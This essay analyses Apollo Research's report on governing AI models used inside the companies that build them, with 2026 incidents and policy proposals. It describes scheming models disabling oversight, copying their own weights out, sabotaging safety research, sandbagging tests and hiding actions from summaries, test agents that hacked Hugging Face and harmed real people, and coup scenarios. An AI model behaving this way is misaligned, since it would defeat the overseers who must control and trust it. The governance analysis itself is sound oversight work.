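# Governing AI Models Used Inside the Companies That Build Them: Apollo Research's "AI Behind Closed Doors"

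## What the report says is missing, and why it matters

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* examines how the companies that build the most capable AI models use those models internally, before or instead of selling them. Apollo is a London-based organisation, founded in 2023, that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Nine people wrote the report, most of them at Apollo: Charlotte Stix, Matteo Pistillo, Girish Sastry, Marius Hobbhahn, Alejandro Ortega, Mikita Balesni, Annika Hallensleben, Nix Goldowsky-Dill and Lee Sharkey. They posted it as a preprint on 16 April 2025, and Apollo published a summary on its website the next day. Apollo places the report in the first strand of its policy work, which makes the basic case for governing internal deployment.

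Internal deployment means making an AI system available for access or use only within the organisation that developed it, while external deployment means making it available to customers or the public. For example, a company deploys a model internally when its engineers start using it to write code, even if nobody outside the company has heard of it.

"AI Behind Closed Doors" argues that almost no rules cover internal deployment. By early 2025, several leading companies had published frontier safety policies, which commit them to testing models for dangerous capabilities and applying specified safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. Many of these policies focused on testing before public release. Existing and proposed laws added little, because those that might cover internal use did so only under certain interpretations.

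Apollo contrasts this with chemistry, biology, nuclear power and aviation, where strict rules govern how companies handle dangerous products whether or not they sell them. Apollo found that companies across these industries assess risks, work under oversight, pass safety-critical information to particular recipients, and limit which of their own staff can access what is dangerous. A laboratory that stores a dangerous pathogen, for example, has to secure it even if it never plans to sell it. The comparison supports Apollo's point that a product can be dangerous before it is sold. It helps less with deciding what to restrict, because a regulator can list pathogens in advance, while an AI company often learns what a new model can do only by testing and using it.

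"AI Behind Closed Doors" bases its argument on two dangers. The first is that people could lose control of a model used inside the company, especially if the model is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The second is that a company, or a few people in it, could gain great economic and political power without anyone outside noticing.

### An earlier warning from METR

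METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had made part of this case in January 2025 in a short post, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. The post was partly self-criticism, because METR counted itself and Apollo among the evaluators whose earlier work had focused on testing before release.

Testing before release suits products whose main danger is to the buyer. METR's examples are crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys and clinical trials for medical devices. A powerful AI model can harm outsiders while it is still on the company's own servers. Thieves could steal its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Employees could misuse it for ideological or practical ends. The model itself, working as an agent without step-by-step direction, could pursue goals nobody gave it. It might sabotage research, copy its weights out of the company's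 hardware, or persuade or coerce people into supporting it. A test just before release does little to prevent theft, and it comes too late to prevent harm that has already happened during training or internal use.

METR also noted in a footnote that training is harder to reverse than use. A company can end the risks from public or internal use by withdrawing the model, but it can't remove the risk of theft by halting training, because the weights already exist.

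METR wanted companies to forecast what their next models could do, and to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also wanted them to keep testing before release. It asked for tighter security, better monitoring, published policies on internal risks and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Three months later, "AI Behind Closed Doors" added a fuller account of what internal use consists of and a procedure for governing it.

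### How internal use differs from public release

The account has three parts: the system, the people or machines that use it, and the work they give it.

Companies often use different AI systems internally from the ones they sell. They usually train a public model to refuse dangerous requests and add filters around it. They may also keep a "helpful-only" version, which is trained to do whatever the user asks and has none of those protections. This version will try to help someone break into a computer network, which the public version would probably refuse to do. Companies have good reasons to keep one, since testers can't measure how much harm a model could do if it refuses their requests. Internal systems may also have permissions that no customer gets, such as the ability to change the company's code, run commands, use its computing power and work on successor models. Apollo Research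 adds that staff may start using such a system before anyone has fully assessed it and discover what it can do as they go, a practice the software industry calls dogfooding.

An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows that internal testing can harm other companies even when no customer misuses a model. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released, and had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks for the test. The models chained several vulnerabilities together and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others.

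Access also varies, since a company may open a model to its whole workforce, to chosen teams or to a few leaders. Neither extreme is clearly safer, because wide access gives more people the chance to misuse or leak the model, while narrow access leaves fewer colleagues able to notice misuse by the people at the top. The greatest concern in "AI Behind Closed Doors" is that the users may also be other AI systems. The report describes a loop in which a company uses a model to automate part of its AI research, the research produces a more capable model, and the company uses that model as a better automated researcher, with people seeing less of the work each time.

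The work ranges from light help, such as answering a question or tidying a memo, through support for an employee who checks the results, to acting as a virtual worker that carries out a project from start to finish. For example, a company lawyer might use an unreleased model to shorten a contract, while a helpful-only copy of the same model runs for days with permission to edit the code that trains its successor, and a second AI system reviews its changes. Both are internal deployments of the same model, so a rule based only on whether the public has access, or only on the model's test scores, would treat them alike.

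### Why a company might keep its best model

Apollo forecasts that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them, for long periods and perhaps for as long as they are in use. It gives two incentives for companies to keep these systems internal.

One is the automation of research. Skilled AI researchers are among the scarcest resources an AI company pays for. A model that can do some of their work is worth more to its maker than its subscription price because it speeds up development of the next model, and the gain compounds if the next model is even better at research. Computing power used to serve customers is also unavailable for the company's own research.

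A company may also keep a model internal to deny rivals access to it. Once a model is public, competitors can measure it, train their own models on its answers and judge how far behind they are. A company that believes the race to human-level AI will have a single winner has reason to show as little as possible. Apollo Research points out that this secrecy also shields the company from outside oversight, whether or not the company wants that. "AI Behind Closed Doors" cites expert predictions that the most advanced systems will match or surpass human abilities by 2030, and argues that there is little time to set up rules.

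Companies have strong incentives to release their models, which count against the forecast. Sales help pay the high cost of training and running large models. A public lead attracts investors and staff, as well as customers who are slow to switch.

In April 2025, the case that companies would start releasing less of what they built rested almost entirely on reasoning about their motives, with little evidence from what they had done. OpenAI had held GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023, and it had kept Voice Engine, a tool that imitates a person's voice from a short recording, from general release for more than a year. Both cases show that a company can hold back a finished system for a long time, but neither supports the reasoning about motives. OpenAI said it had spent the six months with GPT-4 on testing and safety work, and it held back Voice Engine because of the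 potential for fraud and impersonation, while letting a small group of outside partners try it.

### First reactions

The press repeated the report's diagnosis within days and did little to test it. ZDNet's *Researchers sound alarm* (2025), published on 25 April, put the report's most dramatic scenario, a few secretive companies crushing free society, in its headline. It did identify what was new in the argument, which was Apollo's focus on the companies themselves when most research on the dangers of AI looks at malicious outsiders. Gülen (2025), in *Why we must govern AI used inside tech companies*, described the lack of governance as a significant gap and repeated the warning that the chance to regulate was slipping away.

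Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, gave the report one line in April 2025 and disputed nothing in it. He shared its premise, writing that week that developers need to ensure their models are aligned (that they pursue the goals people intend) during internal deployment and eventually during training, not only after release. He favored wider disclosure than Apollo, whose proposals would send safety information to chosen recipients such as cleared staff and government agencies. He argued that people who fear concentrated power and distrust the government should want the companies to be open with the public as well.

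### The forecast against the events of 2026

The "internal first" forecast is informative only if it means that companies will get important work out of a model well before outsiders can use it, or will never let outsiders use it. In a looser sense, every model is internal first, because a company has to build a model before selling it.

An unreleased model has already done important work. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Anyone who judged the state of AI that month by the products on sale would have underestimated it.

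OpenAI later reported that the model behind the Erdős result, which it had designed to work alone for very long periods, showed unwanted behaviour during limited, monitored internal use that existing evaluations had not caught. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under continued monitoring. It concluded that test conditions never perfectly match real use, so a company needs a stage of restricted use as well as tests. This supports Apollo's claim that internal use carries risks of its own, but it also complicates Apollo's low opinion of dogfooding. Learning from internal use is a poor substitute for testing, but here, because OpenAI limited and monitored that use, it exposed problems that testing had missed.

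Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, comes closest to the future Apollo described. Mowshowitz's *AI #162* (2026) described the company's initial approach as keeping the model internal "until they are ready". Anthropic then gave cybersecurity companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair critical software before others attacked it. In *AI #163* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic could have used the model to attack everyone else's systems, and that it was lucky for all of us that it did not. Anthropic's ability to do this is a concrete example of the hidden power that worried Apollo. Mowshowitz attributed the good outcome to the company's choice and named no rule that would have required it.

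The motives match the forecast less well. Apollo pictured a company hiding its best model from rivals and regulators, but Mythos was publicly known, and Anthropic held it back because of what attackers might do with it. The White House also asked Anthropic not to widen access further, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. Officials feared that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong hands, and they doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both more customers and the government.

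Mythos also reveals a gap in the definitions. Apollo's wording counts a deployment as internal only if the developer reserves the model for itself, so a model that a few dozen security companies can use no longer qualifies. Yet the public still has no access to it, and few outsiders can examine it. Rules that apply only to "internal" models would lapse as soon as a company gave its first partner access. Such limited releases may become common. Within about a week of Mythos, OpenAI followed with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it offered only to vetted researchers and organisations. *Too dangerous to release*, a 2026 feature on the two models, raised the possibility that makers of leading models might not release them widely at all.

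The companies were still trying to bring these models to market. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outsiders access to their restricted models, and the White House would have had little reason to ask Anthropic to stop widening access to Mythos if the company had meant to keep it to itself. Even so, a developer can release models regularly and always have a better one in use internally. The events of 2026 therefore bear out the first half of the forecast, that the strongest models do significant work inside companies before the public sees them. They give little support to the second half, that companies will stop releasing them. Where companies did hold models back, the reasons were mostly security and a shortage of computing power.

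Delaying a model's public release for safety can even make Apollo's problem worse. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post on the AI Futures Notes blog, was written when Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public for more than four months and the US government had used export controls to delay another model, Claude Fable. A later version of Fable has since gone on public sale. The post warns against delaying public release unless the company also delays development and internal use. If only the public release is delayed, the developer can keep using the model, including for research on the next one, and the gap between what the company has and what everyone else knows about grows each month. During such a delay, any limits on the model's use have to come from inside the company.

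## Deciding whether a model may be used inside the company

Apollo Research's procedure for internal deployment mainly targets the danger that a company will put a scheming model to work on AI research, and that the model will gain resources and shape its successors before anyone notices. Apollo illustrates this with a hypothetical system whose only instruction is to improve AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to a third, so the developers give it harder projects, more computing power and less supervision. Then it meets obstacles, such as ethics reviews, legal checks and staff who want to change its goal. Whenever it gets around one and the research speeds up, training reinforces the behavior. In time it might hide copies of itself, weaken the monitoring software, sabotage safety research that could expose it, or alter the training of the next model.

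Experiments give some support to the start of this story. In controlled tests before April 2025, models slipped subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable oversight mechanisms, and tried to copy what they believed were their own weights to other servers. Researchers set up those tests to look for such behaviour. Apollo offered no case of a model building up power over months inside a company.

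Faster AI research would leave people less time to notice problems. Apollo starts from an estimate that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so developers can match today's performance a year later with a third of the computing power. It then supposes that automated AI researchers raise the gain to ninefold a year. A ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, so an ordinary year's progress would take six months. This doubles the rate of progress, though Apollo describes it as tripling. Tripling the rate would require a 27-fold gain each year and would fit an ordinary year's progress into four months.

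A doubling is close to what METR reported in November 2026. It found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

### Three documents and two bodies

Apollo wants each company to write three documents. The first, a frontier safety policy, already exists at most leading companies. It contains tripwires, which are predetermined test results or capability levels at which the company must act. Apollo would apply the tripwires before internal use as well as before release, and it would add two kinds of test. A scheming evaluation checks whether a model covertly pursues goals of its own. A control evaluation checks whether the company's safeguards would stop the model if it were scheming. Apollo treats scheming tests as the minimum and expects control tests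 to become necessary as models improve.

When a model crosses a tripwire, the company has to apply the safeguards it promised. These could include requiring two people to approve a sensitive action, as the US military does with nuclear weapons, or limiting how much critical code the model may write on its own. Apollo also wants security strong enough to keep outsiders from stealing the weights and to keep the model from copying itself outside the company.

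The second document, an internal usage policy, lists which staff and which AI systems may use a model, and for what purposes. Permissions become narrower as models become more capable. The third document, an oversight framework, connects the other two and sets out who enforces them, what information the enforcers can demand and what tools they have.

An Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff would test each model and enforce the limits on it. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would decide whether the company may use the model. Apollo prefers a board of independent outside experts because employees have more conflicts of interest. For models that raise national security concerns, it suggests that government agency officials could fill the board instead.

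### One model through the six steps

The appendix to "AI Behind Closed Doors" puts these pieces in order. An imaginary model called Heron, with invented details and numbers, will serve as an example.

1. The team tests Heron, with help from outside specialists, and applies the promised safeguards. Heron can do several days of research engineering alone, which crosses one tripwire. In 3 of 200 scheming tests it switches off a logging tool and leaves this out of its summary, which crosses another. The team cuts Heron's internet access, records every command it runs and locks it out of the code that monitors AI systems.

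2. The team sends the board a report on the tests and safeguards, along with a system card describing what Heron can do. The board is uneasy about the three failures and asks for longer tests, in which Heron works for a week instead of an hour.

3. The board approves Heron for internal use and writes the usage policy. Fifteen security-cleared researchers get full access, and 200 engineers may use Heron for coding in a sealed environment. Sales and product staff get no access. Another AI system may read Heron's work to look for errors but can't give it instructions. Heron may write up to 10% of the code that trains its successor without human review, and an engineer has to approve anything beyond that.

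4. The board tells the team what it has decided. Only then does the team open access, using accounts that enforce the limits.

5. The board gives the system card and usage policy to the staff who will work with Heron, and shares safety information with a government agency.

6. The team keeps testing Heron, and the board keeps checking how people use it. Two months later a dashboard shows that Heron's unreviewed share has reached 13%, because two groups were counting separately. The software locks Heron out of the training code, and the board orders engineers to review everything it has added.

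The limit on code is easy to monitor, but it measures the amount of code, not its importance. A few lines that change what a successor model learns could matter more than thousands of lines of routine work, and a scheming model would have good reason to put its sabotage in the unreviewed 10%. The board would do better to require human review of the most sensitive files, no matter how little of the code Heron writes.

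### When internal deployment begins

The first of the six steps already involves running the model. Read literally, Apollo's definition of internal deployment includes giving a model to the team that tests it. But the six steps imply a narrower meaning, in which deployment begins when staff can use the model for ordinary work.

Companies could still define the start of internal deployment in a way that suits them. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public*, a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a METR chart that dates each of Anthropic's internal models from the day most employees could use it. By that definition, a small research group could work with a model for weeks before it counted as deployed. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic had delayed the "full" internal deployment of a model, so some employees may have used it before then.

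A rule based on what a model is used for is harder to get around. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that companies use a new model only for safety testing until a fixed period has passed. A group of thirty researchers would then have to wait as long as the rest of the company to use it for other work.

Safety testing carries risks of its own, as OpenAI's accidental break-in at Hugging Face showed. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported a similar problem in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). During one of its hacking tests, AI agents went beyond their assigned task and took sustained action against real people. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet controls,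 began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By October 2026 it could resume most of its testing. The institute described the incident as one of several across the sector in which AI agents under evaluation did things their operators had not intended.

These incidents suggest a change to the first step of Apollo's sequence, in which the team tests the model and then applies safeguards that match the results. Live monitoring and limits on internet access need to be in place before the first test.

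### A model that passes the tests

A scheming model might also behave well during testing. It could sandbag, meaning deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, so that the company applies weaker safeguards. Apollo Research acknowledges that scheming can therefore undermine every other safety test, and warns that failing to find a dangerous capability doesn't prove the model lacks it.

Apollo proposes several layers of defence, so that one catches what another misses. These layers are less independent than they look, because the team's choice of safeguards and the board's decision about who may use the model both depend on the test results. If Heron had hidden its three failures, the team might have left its internet access on, and the board might have opened the model to the whole engineering department.

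Control evaluations are useful even when testers can't tell whether the model is lying. Testers can act as a scheming model, try to slip harmful code past the reviewers and count how often they succeed. The result depends on the quality of the testers' attempts, though, and a model that programs better than they do may find a route they missed. A company could rely less on both kinds of test by setting some limits in advance and keeping them even when the tests find no problems. For example, it could bar every new model from editing the software that monitors it.

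### Who can overrule the board

The board's independence is fragile because the company appoints it. Apollo concedes in a footnote, citing OpenAI's experience, that an outside board may fail if others can disband or overrule it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. That board had full legal authority over the company, which the board Apollo proposes would not necessarily have.

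The board would also depend on the company for information. Apollo suggests that the board review internal usage every day, but outside experts with other jobs would hardly have time to do that themselves, so they would mostly see what the team chose to show them. Apollo does give the board ways to check what it is told, including audits, outside assessments and channels for staff to report concerns. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), which cites Apollo's report, proposes internal auditors as a further check. Internal auditors normally test whether a company's controls work and report to its board instead of to the managers who run those controls. They could tell the board if the team's account was wrong, though they would also be company employees.

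A government veto would be harder for a company to ignore. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for legislation on advanced AI. He wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or deploying it internally, and the government to have the power to block either activity if the risk to the public is unacceptable. He would require the government to follow a defined administrative process, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

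Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supported the government veto but expected many problems with it. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. He doubted that any process could avoid contested judgment calls, because the science of measuring AI risk is too weak, but he still preferred a veto to trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. The weak science would also affect Apollo's board, which has to make the same judgments.

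### Was governance really absent?

"AI Behind Closed Doors" states in its conclusion that no governance of internal deployment exists, but one of its footnotes contradicts this. OpenAI's safety policy of April 2025 covered "significant agents deployed only internally". In its policy, Anthropic aimed to ensure safe use by its own employees, promised stronger protection against insiders as its models advanced, and listed the ability to do AI research autonomously among the capabilities that could trigger safeguards. Both companies had these policies before Apollo published, but they lacked most of the measures Apollo proposed, especially a body outside management with the power to refuse internal use.

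Apollo also cited evidence that companies weren't monitoring internal use in early 2025. That has changed at OpenAI, which in 2026 restricted and monitored internal use of the model behind the Erdős result. Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one model, and in November 2026 it adopted a 14-day wait before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei described Anthropic's recent measures as voluntary and unilateral first steps. The company can drop them at will until it formalises them, which he said it hoped to do over time.

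In October 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute also warned, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, that AI progress had outpaced several of the methods used to manage risk, especially because risks now emerge earlier, during development. The institute plans to work with companies on new practices that could later inform technical standards. It is not seeking to make any of them mandatory.

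Members of Parliament wanted more than that. A month later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed controls on internal deployment among ten gaps in AI regulation. "Absent" was too strong a word for what companies had promised in April 2025, but it was more accurate for rules that anyone outside a company could enforce.

### A fixed wait before internal use

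Apollo's procedure sets no minimum time for any of its steps. A company racing competitors has reason to hurry its team and board, and Apollo warned that automated research could leave too little time between models for proper checks. annawang's proposal would have a legislature set a minimum wait.

During training, a developer regularly saves copies of a model, called checkpoints. Under the proposal, the developer would send an independent auditor a hash of each checkpoint it might want to use. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. It doesn't reveal the weights, but it changes if they change, so the auditor can later confirm that the model in use is the one the developer registered. The developer could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing during a waiting period. This period would start at 10 calendar days and might rise to 90, because some problems take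 longer to surface, such as those that appear when many copies work together or when a model keeps memories across long tasks.

The rule would cover a model family once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. A minimum capability threshold would exempt harmless systems, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

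Training could continue during the wait. annawang considered blocking training too, but thought that would encourage developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing. Better training methods would also accumulate while training was blocked and then produce a sudden jump in capability.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar idea in considering what rules the United States, China and other governments might agree on. Developers would register fingerprints of all their checkpoints with an independent body, and each system would need approval before deployment, even if it were used only inside the company. With only a waiting period, a model could do badly in every test and still go into service when the period ended. To prevent that, someone with the authority to refuse deployment, such as the board Apollo proposes, would have to read the results.

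Ten days is also short for serious testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. Ten calendar days include at most eight business days. METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent three of them on active evaluation.

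Anthropic's 14 days are half the European figure, but Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days and would let an agency extend the period. His proposal is also narrower than annawang's. It would only stop a company from using the new model to make future models more capable, so lawyers and accountants could start using it immediately.

Amodei mainly wants to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next. Lifland estimated how much the waiting period would delay two milestones if it started in January 2027 and applied to every model improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026) did the same for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

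| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays are modest because researchers keep working with the best model that has completed the waiting period, which is only slightly behind the new one. Both sets of estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is only weak confirmation, and Lifland stresses that his figures are highly uncertain. The estimates also measure only the slowdown. Sixty days of testing could be worthwhile for Apollo's purposes even if it barely changed the date of superintelligence, because it might expose a scheming model before the company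 started using it.

Another way to slow AI research is to cap the share of computing power that a company may spend on making its models more capable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judged such a cap about as good as a wait or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, since a cap works immediately while a wait has more lasting effects.

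In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposed that no company use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Brinton would limit companies to publicly released models for their internal research. Either rule would let outsiders find problems that a company's testers had missed, and would prevent a company from secretly using a much better model to build the next one.

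Both rules cause problems for a model like Claude Mythos, which Anthropic kept from the public because of its hacking skills. Anthropic would have had to release it to potential attackers or give up using it for research. Brinton accepts the second outcome, saying in the title that a model that isn't safe for the public isn't safe for AI research either. That makes sense if the worry is scheming, since a model that deceives its users is at least as dangerous when training its successor. But a model that would help criminals break into computers may be safe in the hands of fifteen vetted researchers, so the argument makes less sense if the worry is misuse.

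## Telling governments and outside assessors

The second danger in "AI Behind Closed Doors" is that a few people could gain great power unnoticed. This could happen even if no one loses control of the AI. Apollo Research thinks a sudden surge in AI progress inside one company could be enough.

Outsiders have usually tracked AI progress partly by watching for new data centres and chip purchases. Software improvements require neither, so a company could make rapid progress without these visible signs. It could then run thousands of copies of its model as a workforce that never rests or strikes, and outcompete human businesses in almost any industry. Regulators and trade unions would have little time or leverage to respond.

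A company could gain political power without anyone planning it, if governments came to depend on its AI for advice and strategic operations. Apollo also imagines a deliberate attempt, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next model. A traditional coup needs many people, any of whom might refuse or talk, but a group with AI might need far fewer. The group could plant hidden loyalties in systems that the government uses, hack automated military equipment or develop weapons in secret. Apollo proposes "coup evaluations" to test whether a model can and will help with such a plan, but leaves their design to future research.

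The scenario is speculative, and some versions require armed forces to have automated much of their equipment first. The company could also hide its advantage more easily while building it than while using it. Outsiders would easily notice a company taking over whole industries, but by then they might struggle to stop it.

### The arithmetic of a hidden speed-up

Apollo's estimate that automated research could fit an ordinary year's progress into six months rests on a formula for the efficiency of AI algorithms:

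E(t) = E0 × k^t

Here E0 is the starting efficiency, t is the number of years, and k is the factor by which efficiency grows each year. If k rises from 3 to 9, efficiency triples when 9^t = 3, so what used to take a year takes half a year (t = 0.5). Tripling k only doubles the speed here because the gains compound.

The starting value of 3 is uncertain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Companies' unpublished methods may have improved faster. If k started at 1.9 and automated research tripled it to 5.7, an ordinary year's progress would take about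 4.4 months instead of six.

### What outsiders could see in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on the pace of its own progress, going back to GPT-3.5. The figures track loss in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss is lower when the model predicts unseen text better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

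That doesn't mean OpenAI's models were improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Most of its progress in that period came from later stages of training, which loss doesn't measure. The recent fall looks steep partly because the earlier one was shallow. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI may have been catching up by fixing its pretraining problems and applying two years of ordinary human research at once, which wouldn't require any help from AIs doing research.

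METR had more direct evidence for its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Its staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Their baseline was the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and a speed-up of 1.3 or three times wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

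The cause is open to dispute here too. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that is still updated, that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024. OpenAI introduced reasoning models that year, which work through a problem before answering. AI agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic may have got the same boost from the same training method a year later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined four measures and found that progress on three of them accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived.

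Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of model capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

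These accounts are hard to compare because the companies chose different measures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss figures on 4 December in reply to OpenAI's. But loss also depends on which text a company tests with and how it divides that text into pieces, so even two loss curves may not be comparable. A government agency that could require the same tests from every company would learn more than the public can from voluntary disclosures.

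However, nostalgebraist observed that outsiders could see Anthropic's acceleration in the benchmark scores of its public models. A company that kept releasing models would find it hard to hide a long surge in progress. Apollo's scenario is most plausible if the company stops releasing models or if the surge ends within a few months.

### Who would receive what

Apollo proposes targeted transparency, which means giving safety information to chosen recipients rather than to the public. The AI company's oversight board would make sure each recipient got what it needed.

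| Recipient | What they would receive |
|---|---|
| Staff with access to the model | The system card and the internal usage policy |
| A government agency | The same documents, plus test results, the oversight framework, disaster plans and, where national security is at stake, a safety case |
| The public | An outline of the company's tripwires, its overseeing board and its oversight procedures |

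The company would have to share the system card before using the model internally. Companies normally publish one at or shortly after a model's release, which could be months after their own staff started using it. In the most serious cases, the agency could also veto some of the company's decisions.

Apollo hopes companies will agree to this partly because governments control things the companies need. In return for information, a government could help protect data centres, supply energy, provide land or speed up permits. Anthropic had already called for 50 additional gigawatts of power for AI in the United States by 2027. Governments would benefit too, since they can't design adequate security for a model without knowing what it can do.

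Apollo's list of possible rewards for sharing information includes exemptions from regulation, so a company might win looser rules by handing over what regulators should have had anyway. A company that can get energy and permits without sharing anything would also have little reason to take part.

### When something goes wrong

Some dangers will get past every safeguard, so Apollo wants governments, companies and outside experts to write disaster resilience plans in advance. A plan would set out who can do what in an emergency and how to contain the damage. A government agency would hold the plan, investigate the causes of any incident and request changes.

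The trigger would be an incident, which Apollo defines as anything that invalidates a system's safety case or weakens one of its claims. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose the safety case for Heron, the imaginary model from the six-step example, claims that Heron can't reach the internet. If Heron finds a way online and does nothing there, no harm is done, but the event still counts as an incident because the claim was false.

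This definition includes near misses, which a rule based on actual damage would ignore. But a company could reduce its number of incidents by making vaguer claims, so someone has to reject any safety case that is too vague to fail. Apollo would also have the disaster plan activated for every incident. If Heron's safety case promised that no more than 10% of the successor's training code would go unreviewed, a counting error that took the figure to 13% would set off the same plan as an escape. The plan needs different levels of response.

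Employees may notice problems that the monitoring misses. Apollo recommends an anonymous reporting channel, run by an independent third party, that could pass concerns to the board and to government agencies. Companies would face penalties for retaliating against whistleblowers, including by demoting or reassigning them. Apollo would also protect outside evaluators who had followed the law and the terms of their agreement with the company.

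### Should the public know more?

Apollo would have developers tell the public little about their internal models, mainly to avoid intensifying the race between companies. *Beware delaying public deployment* gives reasons to think that a wide gap between internal and public models is dangerous.

"AI Behind Closed Doors" argues that when a company uses one model internally to build a stronger one, the first model's goals shape the second's. If the first model is pursuing its own goals or serving a small group of people, a safety check before the second model's release may come too late. By then the second model might be able to fake good behaviour, outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it, or escape. Earlier public releases would show society what AI can do, let more outsiders study it and prevent one company from being the only user of the best models.

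The post cites *AI 2027*, a scenario in which only the leading company and a few senior officials see the intelligence explosion, and this secrecy contributes to a lack of effective action. Apollo's proposal would give information to much the same people. A small group trying to seize power might include government officials, and an agency that receives the company's secrets is a poor check on its own officials.

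Public release also has drawbacks, and the post's author thinks the largest may be that rivals could use the model for their own AI research or train their models on its answers. Holding back the first models that could help someone carry out a catastrophic attack would probably also reduce the risk of such an attack in the short term. The author tentatively concludes that prompt release is still better from most perspectives, except that of people focused on misuse over the next few weeks or months.

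But a company can publish information without releasing the model. Test results and figures on the pace of progress would warn the public without giving hackers a new tool, though they wouldn't spread the model's power more widely or let outsiders study it. Such disclosures could still help competitors. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged this when he published the company's loss figures, but he considered shared safety measures more urgent. Anthropic responded by publishing its own figures. Judging by that case, Apollo's concern about racing looks like a weak reason to keep all such figures from the public.

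### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders who read a company's documents learn only what the company put in them. In a footnote, Apollo suggested that resident inspectors, like those at nuclear plants, could review the company's records. By 2026, companies were trying a similar approach called embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee.

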